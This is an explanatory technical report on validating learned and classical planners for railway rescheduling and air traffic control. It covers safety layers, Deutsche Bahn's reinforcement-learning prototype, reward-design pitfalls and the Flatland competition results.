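# Validating learned planning agents in safety-critical transport infrastructure

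## Planning and replanning in railways and air traffic control

Railway traffic management and air traffic control both decide which vehicle may use which stretch of track or airspace, and when. Timetables and flight plans settle much of this in advance, but when trains break down or storms close airspace, somebody has to change the plan while the vehicles are moving. Railway engineers use the term "rescheduling" for changing the times, order or routes of vehicles after a delay or failure. Several operators are now testing software that proposes or chooses the new plan, and some of that software learned how to decide from simulated experience. How much needs to be proved about such a program depends on what it decides and on what would prevent a bad decision from causing a collision.

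*Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) defines a railway conflict as an event in which two or more trains, running at their planned speeds, would occupy the same piece of track at once. One of them then has to brake or stop, so an unresolved conflict usually causes only a delay. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes the dispatching software that Germany's rail infrastructure company is piloting. The software handles conflicts over track, trains that are off schedule, and closed sections. It does not handle cases where two journeys need the same rolling stock or staff, partly because the data are missing.

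Disruptions are hard to manage mainly because they spread. A busy timetable leaves little slack between trains, so one late train delays the next. The few remedies are to change the speed, path, platform or order of trains, and each affects other trains further on. According to *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, including co-authors from the Swiss and German railways, replanning must be done within minutes after an accident or technical failure, but can take up to a few hours for a temporary obstruction.

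### Who decides today

In Germany, dispatchers and signallers share replanning decisions. The dispatcher oversees a long corridor or a larger network, decides the order and routes of trains when traffic is disrupted, and coordinates the signallers. A signaller (Zieger and Richta write "signal setter") sets the routes in a compact area and is directly responsible for safety there. They usually talk by telephone, so each change of plan requires a call. Zieger and Richta report that some of the software's recommendations go unused for this reason, especially when there are many conflicts at once. Dispatchers otherwise rely on experience or on schemes prepared for known scenarios.

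Other countries divide these duties slightly differently. Under the Australian network rules published by RailSafe (2018), signallers have the same core duty of setting routes, but they need authority from a network controller before unscheduled traffic may leave their area. British signallers also decide the order of trains. *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a strategy document from Britain's Office of Rail and Road, warns that overwork can cause errors in those decisions and describes control centres where merging workstations left a signaller with an unmanageable load.

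An air traffic controller both plans the traffic in a sector, a block of airspace, and issues the mandatory instructions that keep its aircraft apart. The railway splits these roles. The UK CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances* requires a clearance, or permission to proceed, to state how far the aircraft may go, by what route and at what level. The crew reads back the safety-related parts, and the controller corrects any mistake at once. If a disruption such as a thunderstorm or military exercise closes part of the sector, the controller reroutes aircraft. This makes traffic less predictable for neighbouring sectors, each of which has to agree where and at what level it will receive each flight.

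Planning and replanning remain largely manual in both railways and air traffic control. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes railway traffic management as largely manual on the German network, which carries more than 40,000 train journeys a day, although staff have various software tools. The lack of automation is clearer in air traffic control, where existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but do not suggest what to do, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

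### A passing loop with two trains

The smallest useful example has two stations, A and B, joined by a single track. A passing loop, L, halfway along the track lets two trains stand side by side. Each half of the line takes 10 minutes to cross and holds one train at a time. Train 1 (A to B) and train 2 (B to A) both leave at minute 0, pass at L at minute 10 and arrive at minute 20.

If train 1 leaves d minutes late, the dispatcher can hold train 2 at L until train 1 gets there. Both trains then arrive d minutes late, so the total delay is 2d. The dispatcher can instead let train 2 through first. Train 2 then arrives on time, but it occupies the half next to A until minute 20, so train 1 cannot start before then and reaches B at minute 40. The total delay is 20 minutes for any d up to 20. The two totals are equal at d = 10, so the best decision changes there.

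| Train 1 leaves late by | Hold train 2 at L (train 1 + train 2) | Let train 2 through first (train 1 + train 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 + 5 = 10 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| 10 minutes | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| 15 minutes | 15 + 15 = 30 | 20 + 0 = 20 |

The decision switches at ten minutes because the railway is minimising total delay. If it instead minimised the longest delay to any one train, holding train 2 would be right up to d = 20, because it limits the worst delay to d. If each minute of delay to train 2 counted three times, because it is a full express, holding would give a weighted total of 4d and the switch would move to five minutes. Even at d = 10, where the unweighted totals tie, holding train 2 splits the delay evenly, while not holding it puts all the delay on train 1. If the trains belong to competing companies, somebody will ask why that decision was made. Germany's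 infrastructure manager has a legal duty not to discriminate between train companies, and Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that the Federal Network Agency is responsible for checking the tool's neutrality.

With equal weights, the simple rule "whichever train is ready first goes first" gets every case right, because holding train 2 is the better choice exactly when train 1 is ready before minute 10. We therefore need the express example to distinguish a good planner from a simple one. If train 1 is ready at minute 7 in that example, the simple rule sends it, causing 28 weighted minutes of delay, whereas keeping it at A would cause 20.

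A planner can also choose the worse plan if it doesn't look far enough ahead. For example, when d = 5, a planner that looks 20 minutes ahead counts only arrivals up to minute 25. It counts ten minutes of delay if it sends train 1 at once and none if it keeps train 1 at A, because the late arrival at minute 40 falls outside its window. It therefore keeps train 1 at A, which is the worse plan. Zieger and Richta find that 20 minutes is often enough in practice, except on single-track lines whose crossing stations are far apart.

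A third train adds a new kind of failure, deadlock, in which trains block one another and none can move forward. This happens if train 3 follows train 1 out of A and both stand at L, filling its two tracks, while train 2 is already on its way from B. Train 2 cannot enter the loop, and trains 1 and 3 cannot leave it towards B. No two trains have come dangerously close, but the line is unusable until somebody backs a train out.

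Scheduling two trains takes only mental arithmetic, but each further meeting of opposing trains can double the number of combinations, so twenty meetings can give about a million. *Quantum computing approach to railway dispatching and conflict management optimization* (2020) describes an earlier test by Harrod on an imaginary single-track line of up to 19 block sections, where a commercial solver needed around 1,000 seconds. Solvers have improved a good deal since, but the German dispatching software has a time limit of 60 seconds.

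### Rules, search and training

Every planner needs a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. For the passing loop, "hold train 2 if train 1 is less than ten minutes late" is a complete policy. Planners differ in where the policy comes from.

Hawk, one of two air traffic agents that Carvell and colleagues tested, is rules-based, meaning that it follows decision rules written by people. Its developers interviewed controllers, talked to instructors, read training material and turned what they learned into a decision tree, with one set of rules for keeping aircraft apart and another for shortening their paths.

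A classical optimiser searches afresh each time for the best plan under constraints that people wrote. On the passing loop, it would compute both totals and take the smaller. ADA-PMB, the German dispatching software, does this at scale by mixed-integer programming, which treats choices such as "train 1 before train 2" as whole-number variables in a system of equations and inequalities. The solver also calculates a bound, a level of delay that no plan could beat, and the software discards any result whose gap to that bound exceeds 10%. Some optimisers, including the second air traffic agent, Falcon, offer no such guarantee. Falcon repeatedly alters the waypoints and levels of planned flights and keeps improvements, which can produce good plans but does not show how far they are from the best one.

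A learned planner gets its policy by training, usually reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The position paper by Mussi and colleagues gives the standard formulation. At each step t the program observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward R(s_t, a_t). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the H steps of a run:

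E[R(s_1, a_1) + R(s_2, a_2) + … + R(s_H, a_H)]

On the passing loop, the state would be the time and the trains' positions, the action would be which train enters the next section, and the reward would be minus the minutes of delay on arrival. After enough simulated runs with different values of d, the policy should switch at about ten minutes, although nobody programmed that threshold. Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes Deutsche Bahn's learned planner as choosing each train's speed and next target point at every time step.

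For the purposes of this report, ADA-PMB is a classical optimiser, although Trackopedia calls it AI-supported. It has a trained component, which predicts speed profiles and passes them to the solver as hints. But the solver does not have to use the hints, and the plan must still satisfy the written constraints and the 10% gap.

Testing any of these programs involves verification, which checks that the program meets its written specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its real use requires. If the specification for the passing loop is "minimise total delay and never send two trains into the same half", an engineer can check the program against it for every d from 0 to 20. A planner that switches at exactly ten minutes would pass verification but could still fail validation if, for example, train 2 is full of commuters and train 1 is running empty to a depot.

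### What keeps the vehicles apart

"Never send two trains into the same half" is a hard safety constraint: a plan that breaks it is unacceptable, however punctual it is. Total delay is an objective, used to rank the plans that satisfy the constraints. ADA-PMB's mathematical model includes technical conditions for safe operation among its constraints and uses delay at passenger stops as its objective. But writing a constraint into a planner's model does not enforce it, since the model or its data may be wrong. Something outside the planner must enforce it, and the two sectors do this differently.

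On railways, a safety system called the interlocking refuses any route or signal setting that could bring trains into conflict. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) explains that a signal clears only after the control system has locked the points in position and locked out every conflicting move, whether a person or an automatic system requested the route. If a planner can only request routes, its developers do not have to show that it never requests a conflicting one, because the interlocking would refuse it, but they still have to show that the planner keeps delay low, avoids deadlock and treats companies fairly.

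That argument has gaps. Signalling equipment is designed to fail safe by stopping trains. Staff then get traffic moving again under special procedures, which the Office of Rail and Road points out have few engineering controls behind them and depend on discipline and clear communication. A planner that kept issuing advice during such a failure would lack most of the protection that signalling normally provides. Signalling can also fail unsafely, as it did at Clapham Junction in 1988. Some permissions never pass through the interlocking. At Hockham Road in 2016, a shift supervisor who had not noticed an approaching train allowed a tractor over a level crossing, and the two collided.

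Air traffic controllers keep aircraft separated mainly by issuing instructions. The UK CAA's *SERA.8005 Operation of air traffic control service* requires each clearance to provide separation between the flights it covers. The usual vertical minimum is 1,000 feet, rising to 2,000 above about 41,000 feet. The basic course for British trainees gives 5 nautical miles horizontally as the alternative, and defines a loss of separation as two aircraft breaching both minima at once. Trainees also learn a fail-safe technique, described by Carvell and colleagues, in which the controller tries to leave aircraft on paths that would stay separated even if no further instruction came. An aircraft cannot stop and wait, so the technique has to provide some of the protection that a red signal gives on a railway.

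Warning systems on the ground back up the controller, and the last safeguard is collision avoidance equipment on board, which detects a nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend. Under the international concept for air traffic management, this equipment does not justify asking less of a planner in the way that a railway interlocking might. *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a working paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets out three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. The third must work independently of the second and does not count towards the level of safety required of the second. So even if on-board equipment caught nine out of ten of a planner's errors, the planner's developers could not ask for a standard ten times looser.

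The last layer, the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), can also override the controller. The collision of a Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 over southern Germany in July 2002 revealed that states were giving pilots different advice on what to do when the controller and ACAS disagreed, FlightGlobal reported. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow ACAS even against a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear, and is not responsible in the meantime for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. Software in the controller's place would need to recognise the pilot's first report and stop instructing the aircraft.

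A planner that issued clearances on its own would therefore have to meet the safety standard for separation, as well as show everything a railway planner must show about delay. Regulators have not yet settled how to demonstrate that a planner meets this standard. Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA study of aircraft that would separate themselves automatically, found no basis in current regulations for authorising an aircraft operator to rely on automation as its means of separation.

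## How a learned planner is trained and how it fails

Deutsche Bahn's learned planner is a prototype for its Capacity and Traffic Management System (CTMS), which the company wants to use to draw up timetables and to reschedule trains during disruptions. The London AI company InstaDeep (2019) announced that it had won the development contract in a public tender. The two companies built their first prototypes between November 2020 and December 2021, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence as a game changer for Capacity and Traffic Management* (2022). Schneider, Roets and colleagues published a detailed technical account in 2024, *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

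A planner that Gorsane and colleagues published in 2023 repaired a finished schedule by choosing from preset changes, such as swapping the order of two trains. The 2024 planner starts from scratch. It drives each train through a simulated railway and uses the record of that run as the schedule.

### What the planner observes and controls

The whole system receives a map of the tracks and points (the movable rails where a track divides), the positions and speeds of the trains, any blocked tracks, and a list of requested runs. Each run specifies where a train enters the area, its stops in order, and where it leaves. A stop can be an exact position or any platform at a station.

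The neural network that decides for a train receives an incomplete description of the railway's state, so Schneider and colleagues treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken. The process is written (O, A, R, P, γ). O is the set of possible observations, A is the set of actions, and R is the reward function. P, the transition function, determines the next state after the trains act, and γ is a discount factor that makes early rewards worth more than late ones. The developers designed O, A and R. The simulator, which models individual points and the physics of each train's movement, supplies P.

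The main part of a train's observation is a tree. It starts with the track between the train and the next set of points (depth 0). At those points it splits into two branches (depth 1), each of which splits again at the following points (depth 2). The branches carry information about the track, the setting of the points and any trains nearby. The tree therefore includes the routes the train can take and whatever is on them, but leaves out most of the map.

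If every set of points offered two ways onward, the number of branches would double at each level. A tree of depth 9 would then have 1,023 branches, more than the 894 tracks in the whole test network, so the tree has to stop early. To make up for this, the developers add a summary of distant trains, with data such as their track numbers, speeds and destinations.

For each train, the planner chooses a speed from a fixed list and sets the points ahead. It decides separately for each train, which is what "multi-agent" means here. With 41 trains and ten options per train, it makes 41 choices among ten options. One joint choice for all trains would involve 10^41 combinations, which is far too many. All trains share one neural network, which the planner applies to each train's own observation. Experience from any train therefore improves the decisions for all of them, but a flaw in the network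 also affects all of them. A separate protection system prevents collisions.

### Reward and training

A train earns +1 for each stop it reaches and another +1 for arriving at its final destination. The reward function subtracts nothing for delay, so time matters only through the discount factor. If r_t is the reward at step t, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

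With a discount factor of γ = 1, a train that arrived an hour late would receive the same reward as a punctual one. If γ = 0.99 and each step lasts 20 seconds, the reward for a stop reached after 10 minutes is multiplied by 0.99^30, or about 0.74, and the reward for one reached after 20 minutes by about 0.55, so the planner gains by arriving sooner. Lowering γ strengthens this incentive but shrinks distant rewards to almost nothing. At γ = 0.95, the reward for a stop half an hour away is multiplied by only 0.01, so the planner gains almost nothing by holding a train now to keep that stop reachable.

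The training algorithm, APEX DQN, fits the network to estimate a quantity called Q(o, a). This is the discounted reward that a train can expect if it takes action a after observation o and acts as well as possible from then on. After each simulated step, the algorithm compares the old estimate with

r + γ max Q(o′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, o′ is the new observation and the maximum runs over the next possible actions a′. It then adjusts the network to narrow the gap. Once training ends, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest estimate. APEX DQN speeds this up by collecting experience from many simulations at once and retraining most often on the steps where the estimate was furthest off.

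Rewards spread backwards through these estimates. The last decision before a stop gains a high value first, then the decision before it, and so on. A choice at a junction 15 minutes before the stop is 45 steps back, and many other trains will have moved in the meantime. This makes long-distance coordination much harder to learn than stopping at the next platform.

Schneider and colleagues trained the network for 13 million steps of 20 simulated seconds each, or about eight years of railway time. This took around 72 hours on 45 processors in a cloud cluster. They used random situations on different parts of the network around Magdeburg, some with blocked tracks. Twenty seconds is fairly coarse for this purpose, since a train running at 160 km/h covers almost 900 metres between decisions.

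### Tests on the Magdeburg network

The full test network has 29 stations, 619 junctions and 343 kilometres of track. The developers measured the share of requested train runs that the planner completed, meaning that the train reached its requested stops and destination. They compared the planner with a greedy rule that runs every train at the maximum permitted speed and picks at random among the routes to its destination.

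| Test | Trains per scenario | Learned planner | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One busy station, 100 scenarios | 10 | 100% | 69% |
| Full network, 72 scenarios | 17 to 41 | 94% | 14% or 16% |
| Same 72 scenarios, central track blocked | 17 to 41 | 94% | 16% |
| Full network, lightest traffic reported | 19 | 100% | 32% |
| Full network, heaviest traffic reported | 41 | 99% | 10% |

The paper gives the greedy rule's score without a disruption as 14% in its table and 16% in its text, but this difference is unimportant. The results for the learned planner are harder to reconcile. According to the text, it completed every run with up to 22 trains, after which its success rate declined slowly towards 90%. Yet the table gives 99% for 41 trains, the heaviest traffic of all. Both can be true if some scenarios with fewer than 41 trains were harder, and Schneider and colleagues do report high variance,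 which they attribute to differences in the trains' positions and requested runs. If so, the number of trains is a poor guide to a scenario's difficulty, and a test report that gave only the traffic level would be hard to interpret.

An average of 94% means that one to three trains per scenario failed to finish. That is a good result for a prototype, but a dispatcher would have to deal with those trains, and any that stopped on a main line would hold up others.

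The blocked-track test is probably the most informative of the set. The developers closed a heavily used track in the middle of the network, and the success rate stayed at 94%. The planner rerouted the trains that had been due to use the track and moved nearby trains out of their way. It had no rule for moving the nearby trains, so it had evidently learned some coordination.

The greedy rule is a very weak baseline, however, because it never makes one train wait for another. Almost any method with some coordination should beat it. Schneider and colleagues did not test a rules-based agent with a few sensible precautions, such as keeping a train out of a passing loop when an opposing train needs the space. Nor did they run a classical optimiser on the Magdeburg scenarios. Their results show that training produced useful coordination, but leave open whether training was necessary.

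Computing a schedule, which covered 42 minutes of train movements on average, took less than 30 seconds in every scenario, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of trains. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) adds that classical methods need over an hour for scenarios with 35 trains. It does not name the method or the computer, so the comparison is hard to assess. The classical optimiser in Deutsche Bahn's dispatching pilot has a 60-second limit, though for a different task. Classical methods can also return their best plan so far when time runs out, so the time they need depends on how good the plan has to be.

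### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The programme has since moved to larger problems. The undated project page, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Capacity & Traffic Management System (CTMS)*, describes a prototype that plans up to 400 train runs over several hours on about 1,000 kilometres of track. After a line disruption, it reschedules 30 to 35 trains in well under a minute. The page gives no success rates for either task, so it doesn't show whether the planner has improved.

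The same page lists learning, classical optimisation and hybrids of the two as methods in development. One project, REINFORCERAIL, runs until 2027 with the French railway SNCF and two universities. It combines learned agents with classical optimisation so that developers can control the quality of the solutions. Before the optimisation starts, it also tries to predict how far a disruption will spread. The CTMS that eventually runs on the network may therefore differ a good deal from the 2024 planner.

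Another project, with the Technical University of Darmstadt, aimed to connect CTMS to an external railway simulation for the first time and was due to finish in December 2024. The Magdeburg results came from a simulator that Deutsche Bahn developed, and the planner was both trained and tested in it. An error in that simulator could therefore inflate the planner's results in every test, but testing in a second simulator would probably reveal it. The project page describes the aim of the Darmstadt work but reports no findings.

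In June 2026 the German government told parliament that CTMS was a working prototype that could plan train runs and reschedule them in simulated disruptions. The government's answer, *Aktueller Stand der Umsetzung des europäischen Systems für das Management* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), says that Deutsche Bahn will develop the prototype into a production system "in the coming years". Five months earlier, Roman Liessner, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had given a lecture on the multi-agent approach. TU Dresden's announcement (2026) describes the approach as decision support for dispatching, with people and software working as a team, which is a more modest role than the automatic control Deutsche Bahn has in mind for CTMS in the long run.

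Deutsche Bahn plans to use CTMS first in Stuttgart, where it would control part of the suburban traffic by 2030, and then in other regions from 2033. Another page by Digitale Schiene Deutschland gives 2029 for the start in Stuttgart. Both Stuttgart dates now look optimistic. CTMS is due to arrive in stages during the third phase of the city's digital signalling project. In May 2026, DB InfraGO's *Digitaler Knoten Stuttgart (DKS), Baustein 3* (2026) announced that the tender for that phase's general planner had closed without a winner because requirements had changed. DB InfraGO closed the tender for buildings and telecommunications for the same reason. The phase is still planned. In July, the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Deutsche Bahn* listed it as the largest of twelve digital projects that Deutsche Bahn wants to complete by the end of 2031.

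### Deadlocks, unfamiliar situations and incomplete rewards

A learned planner can cause a deadlock through moves that each look sensible. Schneider and colleagues warn that a wrong routing decision can lead to congestion or deadlock much later and far away. In the three-train deadlock on the passing loop, train 3 follows train 1 out of A while train 2 approaches from B. Once train 1 has reached the loop, the track ahead of train 3 is clear and the loop still has a free track, so leaving at once gets train 3 closer to its reward. If the observation tree stops at the loop, it leaves out train 2. The summary of distant trains includes train 2, but the network has to infer from a track number and a destination that the trains will meet with no room to pass.

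The reward gives only weak guidance here. Deadlocked trains stop receiving rewards but are not penalized, and training has to link the missing rewards to a departure at least 30 steps earlier, even though leaving early will have been the right decision in most training runs.

Other failures come from situations that were absent from training. Suppose developers train a policy on the two-train version, with total delay as the penalty, but only include delays under 10 minutes. Holding train 2 is then the best decision in every run, so a policy that always holds it gets the same perfect score as the correct policy, which switches at 10 minutes. If training produces the policy that always holds, then at d = 14 both trains arrive 14 minutes late, for a total of 28 minutes instead of 20. Neither a million more training runs nor a test would reveal the mistake if all the delays were under 10 minutes.

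The blocked-track test at Magdeburg offers some reassurance on this point. The developers trained the planner on various disruptions but did not explicitly include that track's closure, and they think it probably never came up in training. Still, the test changed only the location of a familiar type of disruption. It did not cover a different type, such as points stuck in one position, or a different rail network. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) lists the fixed track layout among the planner's limitations. Retraining for Stuttgart might take only a few days of computing, but the Magdeburg scores would not apply to the retrained planner.

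Even perfect training cannot correct a reward that leaves out something operators care about. Digitale Schiene Deutschland says the aim during a disruption is to minimize the overall delay of all trains compared with the previous plan. But as Schneider and colleagues describe the reward of +1 per stop, each train appears to earn credit only for its own stops. On the two-train line, train 1 would then do best to leave as soon as it was ready, and train 2 to leave the loop as soon as the track was free, so the trained policy would let whichever train was ready first go first.

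That rule can produce the wrong decision when train 2 is an express whose delay counts three times, as in the earlier example. The reward omits this weight, so training does not lead the policy to account for it.

Adding up the rewards of both trains would make the planner weigh one against the other, but the discount would then distort the comparison. Suppose each train earns +1 on arrival and γ is again 0.99 per 20-second step. Let g = 0.99^3 be the discount for one minute. Holding train 2 brings both trains in at minute 20 + d, while letting it through brings them in at minutes 20 and 40. Holding is better when

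2g^(20+d) > g^20 + g^40

which is true for d below about 8.5 minutes. At d = 9 this policy would let train 2 through, for a total delay of 20 minutes, although holding it would cost only 18. Values of γ closer to 1 move the switch back towards ten minutes.

Summed rewards would also favour trains with many stops. Delaying a local train with six stops before its destination postpones seven rewards, while delaying a non-stop express postpones one. Few operators would choose those priorities deliberately. Schneider and colleagues suggest a more explicit reward for cooperation among trains as future work, but each added term needs a weight, which developers can also get wrong.

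Like the reward, the Magdeburg success rate doesn't account for how late the trains were. It counts only completed runs, so a planner could score 100% with delays that passengers would find unacceptable. The tests don't show how the planner would perform on Deutsche Bahn's own target.

### Separate policies for departures and routes

Castagna and colleagues, from the Austrian company enliteAI, the Swiss Federal Railways and the Flatland Association, traced part of the deadlock problem to using a single policy for starting a train's journey and for continuing it, which are very different decisions. They work in Flatland, an open-source simulator in which trains move from cell to cell on a grid. At each step a train can keep its current state, stop, go forward, turn left or turn right. A train waiting outside the network enters it by going forward, so the same action starts a journey once and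 then continues it many times.

In one trained single-policy agent, fewer than 15% of forward actions were departures. Training therefore consists mostly of routing, even though a badly timed departure can block the line for every train. The two decisions also conflict. Holding a train back can help traffic as a whole while looking like a loss for that train, and one network has to combine both effects in a single estimate.

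The Maze-Flatland planner has two networks. The first, the dispatching policy, chooses only between "dispatch" and "wait", a much narrower job than a human dispatcher's. Once a train has entered the rail network, the second, the routing policy, takes over for the rest of the journey. The design is "semi-hierarchical" because this order is fixed. In a fully hierarchical planner, the upper policy could call on the lower one at any time.

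Each policy gets an observation suited to its decision. For a departure, this includes the number of trains, how full the network is and how much time remains. It also compares the waiting train's two shortest routes with those of the trains already running, giving the number of cells they share and the distance to each possible clash. On the passing loop, this comparison would show that train 3's route overlaps with train 2's while train 3 is still at A, where waiting could prevent the deadlock. The planner would still have to learn to use this information.

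The routing policy can follow the planned path, deviate from it or stop. Its observation is again a tree, but a small one that describes the track as far as the next place where the train has a choice. Beyond that, it records only distance, travel cost and whether there is a deadlock. The policy also receives the observations of the first train its own train would meet on the shortest path and the first it would meet on the alternative. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input, combines these with the train's own observation. All this assumes that trains exchange information without faults. Even then, the forecast can be wrong because the other trains may change their routes.

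A separate program, the decision controller, skips steps where no decision is needed. For example, it does not run the dispatching policy before a train's departure time or when no route could get the train to its destination in time. Once a train is moving, the controller limits the routing policy to actions that are possible at the train's current position. The networks therefore do not have to learn what simple rules can determine.

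The training also differs from Deutsche Bahn's. A tree search, guided by the current policy, tries out sequences of actions in the simulator up to a fixed limit. The network then learns to imitate the actions of the trains that arrived, and the improved network guides the next search. Castagna and colleagues trained the routing policy first, on increasingly complex networks, and then froze it. They then trained the dispatching policy to imitate a hand-written rule that delays any train whose routes have an immediate conflict, and refined it on scenarios with 10, 20 and 50 trains.

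The training data excluded trains that failed to arrive, so the networks had few examples of how trains get stuck. This could leave the policy poorly prepared once a jam has begun to form, although the lack of examples may not matter much because the search has already looked for better moves.

Splitting the policy does not make up for objectives that the training leaves out. Castagna and colleagues prioritise arrivals and avoiding deadlock over reducing delay. A dispatching policy that repeatedly selects "wait" can hold a train until it no longer has time to reach its destination. The train then counts as cancelled, although no policy selected cancellation. Every train in their experiments also runs at the same constant speed, whereas Deutsche Bahn's planner has to handle six classes of train with different top speeds, acceleration and braking.

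## Learned planners and classical optimisers on the same problem

The Magdeburg tests compared a learned planner only with a greedy rule, so they don't show how a classical optimiser would have handled the same trains. Other researchers have compared learned planners with classical optimisers, mostly on simplified railways. Their results are easier to judge once the reader knows what kind of problem an optimiser solves, and the passing loop problem is small enough to write out in full.

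### The passing loop as a mixed-integer program

The two trains conflict only over the half of the line next to A. Train 1 enters it from A at minute x, train 2 enters it from the loop at minute y, and each needs 10 minutes to cross. Either train 2 waits until train 1 has left (y ≥ x + 10), or train 1 waits until train 2 has left (x ≥ y + 10). A linear program cannot express this either-or choice, so modellers add a binary variable z, which is 1 if train 1 goes first and 0 if train 2 does, and a large constant M that switches off whichever constraint does not apply.

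| Line of the program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| minimise x + (y − 10) | total delay of the two trains |
| x ≥ d | train 1 is not ready before minute d |
| y ≥ 10 | train 2 reaches the loop at minute 10 |
| y ≥ x + 10 − M(1 − z) | if z = 1, train 2 waits for train 1 |
| x ≥ y + 10 − Mz | if z = 0, train 1 waits for train 2 |
| z = 0 or 1 | one train goes first |

Suppose train 1 is 5 minutes late. The solver starts with an easier problem in which z can be any fraction between 0 and 1. With M = 20, setting z = 0.75 satisfies both either-or constraints at x = 5 and y = 10, which gives the easier problem's minimum total delay of 5 minutes. A fractional z doesn't describe a real train order, but the easier problem allows every real plan, so no real plan can have a total delay below 5 minutes.

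The solver then fixes z at 1 and at 0 in turn. The best plan has an objective value of 10 minutes when z = 1 and 20 minutes when z = 0. Since these are the only two cases, the solver returns the plan that holds train 2, along with a bound of 10 minutes, which proves that the plan is optimal.

If time ran out after the first of these cases, the solver would return the same plan with a bound of only 5. The gap would be 50%, far above the 10% that Deutsche Bahn's dispatching software accepts, even though the plan is the best one. A wide gap can therefore result from a weak bound as well as from a poor plan.

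Larger problems need one binary variable for every pair of trains that might need the same section at the same time. If thirty trains all use one section, that section needs up to 435 variables. *An Efficient MaxSAT-DDD Approach for Train Rescheduling via Precedence Propagation* (Kieu, Nguyen and To, 2026) describes the bounds from models with a large constant M as often weak. When the bounds are weak, the solver has to split the problem many times before it can prove that a plan is optimal.

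### What a learned policy returns

A learned policy returns one action at a time, not a full plan. For d = 5 the policy should send train 1 at once, and computing that takes about as long as it would for any other delay. But the result comes without a bound, so if the two trains end up 10 minutes late in total, the network's output doesn't show whether 9 was possible. The Q values are estimates that can be too high or too low. Training also doesn't guarantee that the policy respects a constraint, so developers usually rely on the simulator or a filter over the available actions to enforce it.

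The policy decides faster than the optimiser because most of its computing happened during training, but it is somewhat less adaptable. If train 2 becomes an express whose delay counts three times as much, an engineer changes the optimiser's objective to x + 3(y − 10) and solves again. If a fault closes the section next to A until minute 30, the engineer adds the constraints x ≥ 30 and y ≥ 30. A learned planner can handle such changes without retraining only if its observations included them and they varied enough in training.

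Optimisers also have difficulty with change. Someone has to write each operating rule as a constraint, and rules that do not fit a linear form can slow the solver badly. A learned planner needs only a simulator that reproduces the rule. Its training can also include random breakdowns, whereas an optimiser normally plans for a forecast and solves again when the forecast is wrong.

### The Flatland competitions

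Flatland, the grid simulator that Castagna and colleagues used, became the best-known test of both kinds of planner. Swiss Federal Railways developed it with the competition platform AIcrowd because the railway's detailed simulator was too slow for trying out new ideas, as Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020) explain in *Flatland-RL*. The first competition, in 2019, emphasised reinforcement learning, but a program that used no learning won it.

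The winner, software engineer Mugurel-Ionut Andreica, described his method in AIcrowd's *Winner's Perspective*. His program searched for each train's shortest path through combinations of place and time, and recomputed paths after a breakdown. He found deadlocks the hardest part. To prevent them, he delayed trains so that they still passed through every cell in the planned order, which guarantees that they do not block one another. He had not tried to train a learned planner, but he doubted that one could easily compete, because a wrong move in Flatland is often impossible to undo.

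The 2020 competition, described by Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021) in *Flatland Competition 2020*, had separate categories for reinforcement learning and operations research, the field that classical optimisation belongs to. Trains moved one cell per time step, could not reverse, and broke down at random for 20 to 50 steps. Two trains that met head-on stayed there for the rest of the run. Apart from a tiny bonus when every train arrived, the score for one map was

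1 − (average arrival time ÷ time limit)

with trains that never arrived counted at the time limit. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the average train needed a fifth of the time available. Each entry had 10 minutes for its first plan on a map, 10 seconds for each step after that, and eight hours in total on up to four processor cores. The maps kept getting harder, and the final score was the sum over all maps solved, so it rewarded fast computing as well as good plans.

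| Team | Method | Final score | Trains that arrived | Maps | Score per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver, first overall | Search | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 | 0.82 |
| JBR_HSE, first among learned entries | Learned | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 | 0.64 |
| Netcetera, second among learned entries | Learned | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 | 0.79 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS, fourth among learned entries | Learned | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 | 0.56 |

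Netcetera's planner got a larger share of its trains to their destinations than JBR_HSE's and scored more per map, but it used up its eight hours after 229 maps. Part of its better average comes from never reaching the hardest maps. Even so, a learned planner ranked lower here because of its computing time, the reverse of what advocates of learning usually predict.

The winning program is an optimiser that offers no bound, like the air traffic agent Falcon. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, explains how it works. The program first ranks the trains and plans a shortest path for each in turn, avoiding the paths already planned, a method called prioritised planning. It then repeatedly replans a few trains and keeps the new paths if total travel time falls.

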